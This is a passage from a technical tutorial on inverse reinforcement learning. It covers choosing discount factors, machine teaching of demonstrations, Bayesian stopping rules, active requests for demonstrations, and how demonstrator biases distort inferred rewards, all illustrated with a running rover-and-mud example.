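*N* is the number of recorded state-action pairs, |Π_γ̂| is the number of possible optimal policies and *R*_max is the largest reward. The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with γ̂ and shrinks with the square root of *N*. The second is the error from planning with the wrong discount, which disappears when γ̂ = γ₀. The best γ̂ may therefore be an intermediate value.

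This explains why a shorter horizon might help, but an analyst can't use it to choose one. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.5, the second term alone is 98 times *R*_max, and the largest possible loss is 100 times *R*_max.

Xu and colleagues tested four kinds of grid task, all with a true discount factor of 0.99. Two had rewards only at a few goals, with four goals on a 10 by 10 grid and six on a 15 by 15 grid. In the other two, rewards depended on nearby objects. For each kind, they generated ten environments, computed an optimal policy to serve as the demonstrator, and ran a linear-programming method and maximum-entropy IRL with different discount factors. They then counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator.

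The best discount was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both methods and at every amount of data. With limited data, the number of errors usually fell as the discount rose, then climbed steeply. As demonstrations were added, the best discount started high, dropped sharply, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues explain that with very few demonstrations, a planner has to look far ahead to work out anything about states the demonstrator never visited, and this matters more than overfitting. A short horizon is therefore the wrong choice when demonstrations are very few, as they are at the start of many small studies.

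They recommend choosing the discount by cross-validation rather than by a rule. They drew 20 discounts at random between 0 and 0.99, fitted a reward for each on 80% of the state-action pairs, and kept the discount whose policy made the fewest errors on the other 20%. This discount did almost as well as the best one they could find by checking against the demonstrator's action in every state, and clearly better than 0.99. With ten rover drives, the held-out fifth is two drives, so several discounts will probably tie. Holding out whole drives is also better than holding out single rows, because neighbouring rows often record the same decision.

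Xu and colleagues scored actions in the environment where the demonstrations took place, and did not test whether the recovered reward was right. The inferred dislike of mud, *m*, depends on the discount, so an analyst who shortens the horizon to improve imitation will also get a different *m*. The shorter horizon is reasonable for a robot that will repeat the same task, as long as it plans with the discount that produced the reward. To measure *m*, the analyst should keep the driver's discount and accept the wider interval.

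## Which demonstrations to ask for, and when to stop

Thirty-two drives are enough to predict whether the rover's driver would go round the mud where the detour takes 6 extra steps, if 16 are on the original map, where the detour adds 2 steps, and 16 are on a map where it adds 4. Even a million drives on only one map would not be enough. Let *c* again be the cost of a step. Going round is better by *m* − 2*c* on the first map and by *m* − 4*c* on the second, so the unknown *m* − 6*c* is twice the second value minus the first. For a driver with β = 1, *c* = 1 and *m* = 3.10, it equals −2.90, and the large-sample formula gives the estimate a standard error of about 1.25. The chance of getting its sign wrong, and so sending the robot the wrong way, is about 1%.

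### The smallest set that teaches a reward

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the fewest demonstrations that would teach a task to an IRL method. They assume that the teacher makes no errors and that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights *w*. If the teacher takes action *a* in state *s*, then for every alternative action *b*

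$$w \cdot \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ge 0$$

where μ(*s*, *a*) is the discounted feature totals from taking *a* and acting optimally afterwards. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. Together, the cuts from the complete optimal policy leave the feasible reward set. The teacher wants the smallest set of demonstrations whose cuts leave exactly the same set.

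Their example is a grid of two rows and three columns, with the goal in the top left corner and a discount of 0.9. The top middle cell is grey and the rest are white, so there are two weights. From the top right corner, the optimal policy avoids the grey cell by going down, along the bottom row and up to the goal. It visits five white cells instead of two white cells and the grey one, which means that

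$$w_{\text{white}}(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4) \;\ge\; w_{\text{white}}+\gamma w_{\text{grey}}+\gamma^2 w_{\text{white}}$$

and therefore *w*_grey ≤ 2.539 *w*_white. The demonstration also shows that *w*_white is not positive, since otherwise it would pay never to finish. If a white cell costs 1, a grey one must cost at least 2.539. These two cuts define the whole feasible set, so one demonstration from the top right corner is as informative as the complete policy. From the cell below the grey one, both routes to the goal have the same length. A demonstration from there shows only that grey is no better than white, and a hundred repetitions would add nothing.

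For larger tasks, Brown and Niekum's algorithm, SCOT, works like this:

1. Find the optimal policy for the known reward, and compute the feature totals for every state and action.
2. List all the cuts this policy makes.
3. Remove every cut that the others already imply.
4. Simulate the policy from each starting state, and note which of the remaining cuts each demonstration makes.
5. Pick the demonstration that makes the most missing cuts, and repeat until none are missing.

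On 20 random grids with eight features, SCOT chose an average of 17 state-action pairs, and a policy learned from them was wrong in 0.7% of states. A policy learned from about the same number of randomly chosen pairs was wrong in 10.1%. When Brown and Niekum skipped step 3, SCOT chose 67 pairs and the policy was wrong in 0.6% of states, so the 50 extra pairs reduced the error by only 0.1 percentage points.

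An older method, from Cakmak and Lopes (2012), picks whichever demonstration most reduces the volume of the remaining weight space. It stopped after 8 pairs and left 18.6% of states wrong. One reason is that if a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the weights must lie on a flat surface. A flat surface has zero volume, so the method stops even if many different rewards remain.

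Step 1 requires the teacher to know the reward already, but someone who can write it down has no need for IRL. Suppose we have seven rover maps, with detours of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 14 extra steps, and a driver who makes no errors and for whom *m* is 3.1 times *c*. A teacher who knows this needs two drives to show that *m* is between 2*c* and 4*c*, one round the mud on the 2-step map and one through it on the 4-step map. An analyst who doesn't know it can start with the 8-step map and keep halving the range, which takes three drives. The analyst needs only one more drive than the teacher in this example, though a driver who sometimes errs would have to repeat each drive several times.

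Machine teaching can still help to train the people who give demonstrations. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) proposes computing the ideal demonstrations for a practice task with a known reward and guiding novices towards them, in the hope that the novices will teach the next task better. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) found in two experiments that, even without training, people demonstrate a task differently when they mean to teach it than when they simply do it. Standard IRL algorithms learned better from the teaching demonstrations, so it is worth telling demonstrators that someone will learn from what they do.

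An algorithm can also use the fact that it is being taught. Brown and Niekum multiply the usual likelihood by exp(−λ × gap), where the gap is the difference in informativeness between the demonstrations given and those SCOT would choose for the candidate reward. In a simulated ball-sorting task, their method learned faster than ordinary Bayesian IRL. But SCOT had chosen the demonstrations, and a person who teaches less systematically could mislead the algorithm.

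*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* applies the same idea to maps. It first chooses a few maps that together make all the cuts, then chooses demonstrations within them. The researchers generated 50 grid maps and set aside ten for testing. The teacher, which again knew the reward, chose demonstrations from an average of 4.3 maps, and these led to zero regret on the test maps. The same number of demonstrations picked at random came from an average of 5.2 maps and left substantial regret, so the choice of maps mattered more than their number.

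### A rule for stopping

Without knowing the reward, an analyst can still ask how badly the robot might do under the rewards that remain plausible. Trinh and colleagues stop collecting when the answer is good enough with high probability. They measure *normalised regret*,

$$\text{nEVD}(\pi,R)=\frac{V^*_R-V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R-V^{\text{random}}_R}$$

where *V*\*_*R* is the best possible return under reward *R*, and the other two terms are the returns of the robot's policy π and of a policy that moves at random. A score of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than moving at random. Unlike ordinary regret, this score does not depend on the units of the reward.

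The procedure is:

1. Before collecting anything, choose a confidence level α, a threshold ε and a number of samples *N*. Trinh and colleagues mostly use α = 0.95.
2. Record a demonstration and update the posterior with Bayesian IRL.
3. Find the most probable reward and the best policy for it. This is the robot's policy.
4. Draw *N* rewards from the posterior and compute the policy's normalised regret under each one.
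5. Sort the *N* results from lowest to highest and take the one in position *j*, where

$$j=\Big\lceil N\alpha+1.645\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\Big\rceil$$

6. Stop if this value is at or below ε. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The square-root term is a safety margin in case the samples miss some bad rewards. With 1,000 samples, the rule uses the 961st result instead of the 950th, and with 100 samples it uses the 99th instead of the 95th. The formula assumes independent samples, but consecutive samples from a method like PolicyWalk are similar, so the analyst should keep only widely spaced ones.

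For the rover, suppose β and the step cost are both 1 and all values of *m* from 0 to 10 are equally likely at the start. The robot plans to go round the mud, which is the right choice if *m* is above 2 and gives a normalised regret of 0. If *m* is below 2, the normalised regret is 2, because a random policy would choose wrongly only half the time. With 1,000 samples and any threshold below 2, the rule therefore stops when at most 39 samples have *m* below 2. The posterior probability that *m* is below 2 is 12% after three dry drives in four, 6% after six in eight and 3.3% after nine in twelve. An analyst who checks after every fourth drive would usually stop at twelve.

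This example also shows a weakness of normalising. The rule gives the same weight to a driver with *m* = 1.9, for whom the detour loses 0.1 per drive, as to one with *m* = 0. When the reward has a natural unit, such as one rover step, ordinary regret is often more useful. After four drives, three of them dry, the probability that going round loses more than one step per drive is only 1.8%, so an analyst who can tolerate that loss could stop there.

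The rule grew out of *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) suggested dividing regret by the best possible return instead. This gives an intuitive percentage when returns are positive. The rover's returns are all negative, so the result would be negative too and would fall below any positive threshold. For a robot that places a vase on a table, Brown and colleagues suggest setting the threshold as a distance between where the robot would put the vase and where the person would.

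### How the rule performed

Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones. A convergence rule stops when several demonstrations in a row leave the robot's policy unchanged. A validation rule holds out every few demonstrations and stops when the policy agrees with all the held-out ones. They scored each rule with F1, which is 1 if the rule never stops too early and never misses a chance to stop.

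On simulated grid and driving tasks, their rule scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed even fewer, by a median of 12%, but was much less accurate because it can stop too soon. In the rover example, if the first four drives are dry, dry, muddy and dry, the best guess after each drive is to go round the mud. A convergence rule that waits for three unchanged results would stop after the fourth drive, when that guess still has a 12% chance of being wrong.

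Trinh and colleagues' rule needed fewer demonstrations than both alternatives on two tasks with continuous states, landing a spacecraft and steering round a pit of lava. Its accuracy across the tasks did not differ significantly from the validation rule's, so its advantage over that rule is that it saves the demonstrator time.

The simulated demonstrators in these tests were optimal. In a separate test with a varying share of suboptimal demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and the rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about 20% were. As that share increased, the rule became more likely to stop at the wrong time, but the number of demonstrations it required showed no clear trend.

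Trinh and colleagues then tested all three rules with 11 people, using a threshold of 0.3. The participants gave demonstrations one action at a time through an online interface and did not know which rule was in use. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the learned policy matched what they wanted.

| | Trinh and colleagues' rule | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states needed | 22% | 45% | 64% |
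| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states needed | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. A study of 11 people could easily miss a moderate one, so the results show only that stopping early did people no obvious harm, not that they preferred the outcome. On average, 14% of the grid demonstrations and 8% of the driving ones were suboptimal, although in the driving task people were following reward functions they had written themselves.

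The rule also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated demonstrators, whose states were picked at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect people chose more informative states, which fits what Ho and colleagues found about teaching.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The 95% is a probability under the analyst's model, so it is only as good as the features, the prior and β.

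The prior matters most at the start. In the rover example, the prior put 80% of the probability on values of *m* above 2. Two dry drives then lower the probability of *m* < 2 to 2.7%, and the rule stops. But a driver with *m* = 1, who prefers the mud, takes the dry route twice in a row 7% of the time, and the rule would stop then too. If the prior had run from 0 to 4, the same two drives would have left the probability of *m* < 2 at 15%. If it had begun at 2.5, the rule would have stopped before the first drive, because *m* < 2 would already have had zero probability.

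A wrong β can do more damage on a new map. Suppose the driver has taken the dry route on 30 of 40 drives, and the robot will work where the detour adds 4 steps. With β = 1 and the prior from 0 to 10, the chance that *m* is above 4 is only 1.4%, so the rule lets the robot drive through the mud. If the driver's β is really 0.5, the same 40 drives give an estimate of *m* = 4.2, and the robot should go round. A few drives on the new map would help reveal the mistake, because the driver would go round about 52% of the time instead of the 29% predicted with β = 1.

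A missing feature is the hardest of these problems to notice. If the driver avoids the middle of the grid because of a slope that the analyst has not listed, every sampled reward will put the penalty on the mud instead. The calculated regret will still be low, and the stopping rule will end data collection as usual.

### Asking for particular demonstrations

The samples that tell an analyst when to stop also show where the robot is most likely to go wrong. Brown and colleagues compute the regret from each possible starting state under every sampled reward, take a high quantile such as the 95th percentile, and request the next demonstration from the state where it is highest:

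$$s^*=\arg\max_s\;\nu_\alpha\big(V^*_R(s)-V^{\pi}_R(s)\big)$$

Here ν_α is the α quantile over the sampled rewards. When Trinh and colleagues added these requests to their stopping rule in the grid and driving simulations, the robot needed about 13% fewer states, with no loss of accuracy.

The gain can be much larger. Brown and colleagues found that, on a grid with a barrier and few informative states, random requests needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as requests by risk to reach a low worst-case loss. On grids where most states had informative features, requests by risk did only slightly better than random ones. Choosing carefully therefore helps most when the important situations are rare, such as a single patch of mud on a long course.

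They also simulated a robot learning where to put a vase of flowers on a cluttered table. The robot generated 50 random arrangements of the objects and asked where the vase should go in the one with the highest risk. Over 100 trials, its placement errors were smaller than with random requests.

The main alternative is to request the demonstration with the highest expected *information gain*, the one that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. An earlier method of this kind, in which people marked the good and bad parts of a robot's trajectory, learned more per request than the risk method. But it took 866 seconds to choose each request, while the risk method took 0.01 seconds.

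Brown and Niekum used SCOT's demonstrations as a benchmark for both approaches on 100 random grids. Choosing requests by risk or information gain did better than choosing them at random as the demonstrations accumulated, and choosing by risk came close to SCOT, which knew the reward. A third strategy, asking wherever the demonstrator's action is hardest to predict, ended up no better than random. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows this strategy failing on a grid with a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so a Boltzmann demonstrator picks among them at random, and the strategy requests demonstrations from the jail forever.

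The same paper gives a case where a method that asks about the riskiest state chooses the wrong one. In the first state, one action gains 2 and the other loses 2, and both lead to a second state, where one action gains 10 and the other loses 10. The learner doesn't know which action is which in either state. With a discount of 0.9, the expected regret is 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so the method asks about the first. The answer lowers the average expected regret across the two states from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking about the second state would have lowered it to 1.

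The paper's own remedy is to measure information about regret instead of information about the reward. The two measures can favour different maps, as the rover example shows. Suppose *m* is 1, 3 or 5, with equal prior probabilities, and three of four drives on the original map were dry. One more drive on that map would provide an expected 0.12 bits of information about *m*, while a drive on the map with the 4-step detour would provide 0.16, so the detour map is better for learning *m*. But if the robot will only ever work on the original map, all that matters is whether *m* is below 2. Another drive on the original map would provide an expected 0.07 bits about that, compared with 0.04 for a drive on the detour map, so the original map is the better choice for this robot.

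In one test, on grids with only two starting states, choosing requests by regret brought regret to zero by the 50th step, while choosing them by risk or by information about the reward lagged behind. On grids where the robot might start anywhere, choosing by risk did about as well as either kind of information gain. The paper also proves the first bound on the expected number of requests when demonstrators are noisy, but for ten states, four actions and ordinary settings, the general form of the bound is about 75 billion, too large to help with planning.

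These methods choose where on a map a demonstration should start. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the map itself. After a warm-up that uses each available map in turn, it requests a demonstration on whichever map would add the most information in directions where the estimate is still weak.

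We can do a simple version of this for the rover. A second map helps separate *m* from *c* only if its detour differs in length from the first map's and the driver sometimes takes each route. A standard measure of the combined information is proportional to (difference in extra steps)² × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the dry route on the second map. With a first map of 2 extra steps and a driver with *m* = 3.10, this product is 0.82 for a second map with 4 extra steps, 0.79 for 6 and 0.26 for 8. With 8 extra steps, the driver nearly always goes through the mud, so most drives provide little information.

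Villin and colleagues tested their method on sets of 100 random mazes. Without the warm-up, it reached the same worst-case loss with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. With a warm-up that used a third of the budget, it caught up after about 60. The proof requires a warm-up, but in these tests it mostly delayed the gains. Choosing environments hardly helped when they were all about equally different from one another.

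The demonstrators in these tests were simulated and followed the Boltzmann model exactly, which affected the mazes the method chose. It often requested mazes with no route to any goal. A simulated demonstrator wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the reachable cells are equally good, but a person would probably stop and ask what was wrong.

Lazzati and Metelli also use their worst-case rule to choose which data to request. They pick the data that would most reduce the robot's largest possible loss, assuming the least helpful outcome. For the rover on the map with the 6-step detour, enough drives on that map would reduce this loss from 0.56 to zero, so those are the drives to request.

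Behaviour cloning calls for different demonstrations than IRL does. *DISEIL* (2026) groups the situations in which a cloned policy fails and spreads new demonstrations across the groups. On a simulated robot task called Lift, it reached full success after 9 added demonstrations, 8 fewer than an existing method. This approach makes sense for correcting the robot's actions, but a cloned policy can fail in situations where every plausible reward already implies the same action, and a demonstration there does little to help IRL distinguish between those rewards.

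### A plan for forty drives

A laboratory with one afternoon and one driver could divide forty rover drives like this:

1. Choose the starting states and maps before anyone drives. For a range of rewards that the prior allows, compute which route the driver would take in each case, and drop any case where they all predict the same route. For the rover, this might leave the maps with detours of 2, 4 and 6 extra steps.
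2. Write down the stopping threshold. A reasonable one is a 95% probability that the robot loses less than one step per drive on every map where it will work. Plan to repeat the calculation with β halved and doubled and with a wider prior, and to stop only if every version passes.
3. Record a pilot batch of 12 drives, four on each map in mixed order, and do not stop early however clear the results look. This guards against a lucky start, like the two dry drives that satisfied the rule above. It also gives the driver time to settle in and the analyst a chance to check the recordings.
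4. Record up to 20 more drives in batches of four, each on the map with the highest estimated risk, and check the threshold after each batch. If the twenty run out first, report the risk that remains and leave the threshold where it was.
5. Keep eight drives in reserve. Spread them through the session, draw their starting conditions at random from those the robot will meet in ordinary use, and put some of them on a map that the other drives never use. Nobody should look at them until the reward is final. The requested drives contain too many difficult choices to show how often the robot would be right on an ordinary day.

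## Demonstrators who make mistakes, differ in skill or are still learning

The plan for forty drives assumes that the driver knows every route, wants the same thing all afternoon and errs only in the way the Boltzmann model describes. Few people meet all these assumptions, and the analyst will infer different false preferences depending on which ones the driver violates.

Each of the five drivers in the table could easily produce the usual record of three dry drives and one muddy one. From that record, an analyst who assumes β = 1 and a step cost of 1 will estimate *m* = 3.10 for all of them.

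| Kind of error | The driver | True *m* | False preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Slips more often than the analyst assumes (β = 0.5) | 4.20 | Mud seems less bad than it is |
| Systematic bias | Compares the routes only over their first three steps | 1.10 | Avoiding mud seems worth the detour |
| Lack of skill | Always means to go round, but turns too late one time in four | Anything above 2 | Mud seems tolerable, even if the driver hates it |
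| Lack of knowledge | Notices the short route on only half the drives | 2.00 | Mud seems worse than two extra steps |
| Change over time | Avoids mud three times, then tries it and finds that it does no harm | Now below 2 | A steady, moderate dislike of mud |

Over the first three steps, the routes differ only in the mud. The short-sighted driver therefore thinks the dry route is better by *m* instead of *m* − 2. If *m* is ln 3 (about 1.10), the driver takes the dry route 75% of the time. A planner with the same reward function that looked further ahead would usually go straight through the mud.

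For the driver who sometimes overlooks the short route, let *q* be the share of drives on which they notice it. Then

$$P(\text{dry}) = (1-q) + \frac{q}{1+e^{-\beta(m-2)}}$$

With *q* = 0.5 and β = 1, a driver who is indifferent between the routes goes round 75% of the time. With *q* = 0.3, *m* would have to be only 0.39 to give the same 75%. With more drives, the analyst could estimate this rate more precisely but still could not tell which of the five drivers produced it.

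### How much the answer depends on β

When three drives in four are dry, the best estimate is

$$\hat m = 2 + \frac{\ln 3}{\beta}$$

so the estimated dislike of mud depends directly on how reliable the analyst thinks the driver is.

| β assumed | Estimate of *m* | 95% interval after 300 dry drives in 400 | Best route if the detour adds 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.20 | 3.7 to 4.7 | Round the mud |
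| 1 | 3.10 | 2.9 to 3.3 | Through the mud |
| 2 | 2.55 | 2.4 to 2.7 | Through the mud |

The choice of β hardly matters on the original map, because every positive β puts the estimate above 2. It does matter on other maps, even with more data. After 400 drives the three intervals no longer overlap, so at least two must be wrong, although each looks precise.

The pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. In the Boltzmann model, people make fewer mistakes when the consequences are worse. The driver who turns too late one time in four does so however bad the mud is, so their mistakes contain no information about the size of *m*. The Boltzmann formula still gives an estimate of 3.10 from them.

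One way to measure β is to have the driver play for points. If the driver loses one point for each step and four for the mud, going round is better by 2 points, and a driver with β = 1 goes round about 88% of the time. Forty such drives would measure β to within about 0.5 either way. Even if the analyst knew exactly how often the driver went round in the ordinary task, this uncertainty would leave *m* anywhere between about 2.7 and 4.1. The analyst must also assume that people drive as carefully for points as for their own reasons, and that someone who dislikes mud can ignore that dislike during the game.

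A second map, where the detour adds 4 steps, can replace the game. With a step cost of 1, the log-odds of choosing the dry route are β(*m* − 2) on the original map and β(*m* − 4) on the second, so half the difference between them is β.

### The driver who never noticed the short route

Suppose a driver with *m* = 1 doesn't realise that the rover can cross mud. They would prefer the short route if they knew about it, but all ten of their drives are dry. Maximum-entropy IRL has no finite best estimate for such a record. Bayesian IRL, starting with equal probabilities for *m* = 1, 3 and 5, assigns 93% to 5, 7% to 3 and about three in a million to the true value. A robot using this result would take even the detour that adds 4 steps, although the driver would rather cross the mud.

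The error is in the analyst's choice set, which includes a route the driver didn't know about. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives a similar example from shopping. Someone buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one, and a robot that doesn't account for this will infer that they value flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the choice looks to the robot like the worst possible one under the person's true reward, so its estimate moves strongly towards the opposite reward.

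If the analyst removes the short route from this driver's choice set, the ten drives correctly provide no evidence about *m*. But the analyst has to know that the driver overlooked that route, and the recordings look just like those of a driver with *m* = 30. It is much easier to have every driver take each route once before recording starts.

### Operators of different skill

The best-known comparison of skilled and unskilled demonstrators comes from the Robomimic project. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 200 demonstrations of each simulated task from one experienced operator. On most tasks they collected another 300 from a group of six operators, two of them experienced, two adequate and two beginners. The team then trained policies on the demonstrations and measured how often the policies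 succeeded.

One task was to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded 78.7% of the time with the single operator's data and 52.7% with the mixed data, even though the mixed set was 50% larger. The success rate of a version that also uses earlier observations fell only from 84.0% to 78.0%. The earlier observations may help because people don't act only on what they see at that moment.

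The researchers also split the mixed data by skill. The table gives success rates on the nut task.

| Training data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations from beginners | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 from adequate operators | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 from experienced operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 from beginners and 100 from experienced operators | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the beginners' data to the experienced operators' data improved cloning with memory but worsened plain cloning. Whether to keep poor demonstrations therefore depends on the method as well as on the demonstrations.

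In another test, one operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one that put a can in a bin and one that threw it outside. Plain cloning succeeded 64.0% of the time, compared with 44.7% and 6.0% for two standard offline reinforcement learning methods, even though these methods receive a reward for success and so should be good at using the difference between the attempts. Both had trouble with human data in general, although one had done well on data from machines.

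Robomimic evaluated policies and did not infer rewards, so it provides only indirect evidence about IRL. But its less skilled operators took longer to finish, and an IRL method that assumes equal skill could easily infer that they cared less about time.

Later work on data quality suggests that errors in a consistent direction do more damage than random ones. The Maniformer team's policies, for example, copied unnecessary detours much more fully than jerky movements. Random errors partly cancel when averaged over many demonstrations, but an error that every beginner makes, such as swinging wide at the same corner, remains in the average path.

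### What a wrong model of the person does to the reward

Testing the effect of human biases on IRL is difficult, because researchers can't assign people a bias or look up their true reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people instead. They started from the equation that an ideal planner uses to value each state:

$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big)$$

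Changing one part of this equation at a time produces different biases:

- Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann average adds random errors.
- Changing the probabilities *P* makes a person optimistic, pessimistic or too confident that they control events.
- Changing the rewards *r* produces loss aversion, in which losses weigh more than equal gains.
- Replacing the sum of rewards with their maximum produces someone who cares only about the best moment.
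- Lowering γ, or cutting off planning after a few steps, makes a person short-sighted.

They then ran Bayesian IRL on the simulated behaviour, once with the correct model of the bias and once with a Boltzmann model. When the Boltzmann model was wrong, the inferred reward could be less accurate than the prior, so an analyst would have done better to ignore the demonstrations. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this is evidence that the far reward isn't much better than the near one.

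A model of the demonstrator's bias can be useful even if it is inexact. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann errors. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness gave better results than ignoring short-sightedness.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model of the person can also make the inferred reward very wrong if actions are continuous, such as the angle of a stick. For any dataset and any assumed model, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is very far from the estimate. They change the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the recording, so that an angle of 31.2 degrees becomes very likely but 31.3 does not. They think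 such a person is unlikely to exist.

Their second theorem covers more ordinary people. It requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards by at least some amount *c* as the reward weights θ change. This rules out someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla and then switches to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,E_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

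Here θ* is the true set of reward weights and θ̃ is the inferred set. π* is the person's actual behavior, and π̃ is the behavior the model predicts for the same true reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*_KL, measures how far apart the action probabilities of π* and π̃ are, and is zero when they match. As the model of the person improves, this divergence shrinks, and the upper limit on the squared error in the inferred reward shrinks in proportion.

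In the rover example, a driver with β = 0.5 and *m* = 4.20 goes round 75% of the time, but an analyst who assumes β = 1 would expect 90%. The divergence between the two is 0.092. If *m* must be between 0 and 5, *c* is about 0.037 and the theorem limits the typical error in *m* to about 2.2. The actual error with many drives is 1.1, which is within that limit. If *m* can be as high as 10, *c* is so small that the limit rises to about 23, which is useless because *m* can't be off by more than 10. A driver with a very strong preference almost always makes the same choice, so a small modelling error can change the estimate a lot.

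Hong and colleagues also ran experiments on grids and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, using simulated biases and demonstrations from real people. Small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward. This is compatible with the damage Chan and colleagues found, because treating a very short-sighted person as far-sighted is a large error. The theorem also assumes that the data identify a single reward, and it limits only the error in the weights. Even a small error in the weights can cause a large loss of return in a new environment.

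### When a known bias helps

Errors can also provide information that perfect choices don't. Suppose *m* is either 3 or 5. A driver who never errs goes round the mud in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from the drives which value is right. Now suppose the driver makes no random errors but believes that the detour adds 4 steps when it adds only 2. This driver goes round if *m* = 5 and through if *m* = 3, so an analyst who knows about the false belief can determine *m* from a single drive. An analyst who doesn't know about it would conclude from a drive through the mud that *m* is at most 2. Random errors also help, but more slowly. A driver with β = 1 provides about 0.07 bits of information per drive about whether *m* is 3 or 5, and 1 bit would settle it.

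Chan and colleagues tested this idea on 20 randomly generated tasks, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. For every bias except loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did, if the analyst knew the bias exactly.

They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car with one of four reward functions had to merge into traffic. A planner that looked 7 steps ahead behaved in much the same way with all four, so its behaviour provided less than 0.01 of the 2 bits needed to tell them apart. The behaviour of a planner that looked 3 steps ahead provided 1 bit, because it went off the road to overtake the car in front if its reward function put enough weight on speed, and otherwise merged.

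Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly on purpose. A small study would first need to check that people can do this consistently, because all the gains in their experiments depended on knowing the bias. The result is more useful as a reason not to discard imperfect demonstrations automatically.

### Learning the bias from data

An analyst who doesn't know the bias could try to learn it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the demonstrator will do. Once the network has learned how the demonstrator plans, the analyst can hold it fixed and search for the reward function that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour on a new map.

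Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their planning, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. One, which they call strong, is that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. They then tried two ways of training a network to model the person's planning. In the first, the analyst knows the person's reward on some maps and trains the network on those. In the second, the analyst assumes that the person is close to optimal and trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts both the network and the estimated rewards to fit the person's behaviour.

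They tested both on 14-by-14 grids with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. Six made no random errors. One of these was optimal, and the other five were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or tempted by nearby rewards in one of two ways. The remaining six were noisy versions of the first six. Each run used 8,000 demonstrated policies. The score is the return from planning with the inferred reward, as a share of the best possible return.

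| Approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias, with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the bias with neither | 2.6% |

Learning the bias therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with help. Without that help, the method failed badly, as the last row of the table shows.

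All of these approaches used the same kind of network, which plans only approximately. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the two learning methods scored 86.9% and 86.2%. Shah and colleagues conclude that planning approximately lowers performance more than learning the bias raises it, but the detailed results are less clear-cut. The exact planner scored at least 96% with four of the five biased demonstrators who made no random errors, but only 8.7% with an unbiased demonstrator who did make them. Since real people make random errors, this planner would be a poor choice for them. A fairer comparison would have included an exact planner that allowed for such errors.

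Two years later, Chan and colleagues called the benefit that Shah and colleagues had found very limited, and repeated the earlier paper's explanation that the network was too brittle. In their own tests, Chan and colleagues gave the analyst a perfect model of the bias to see how much a better learning method could gain, and found that it could gain a great deal.

A few dozen drives are too few to train a network that needs thousands of policies. Small studies can still use known rewards by having people play for points, because this requires estimating only one number, β.

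### Ranking the demonstrations

Ranking methods ask which demonstrations were better, without requiring any of them to be good. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues published in 2019, starts with demonstrations that someone has put in order. It then looks for a reward function that gives the better ones higher returns, using the formula

$$P(A \text{ ranks above } B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

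where *R*(*A*) is the total reward along trajectory *A*.

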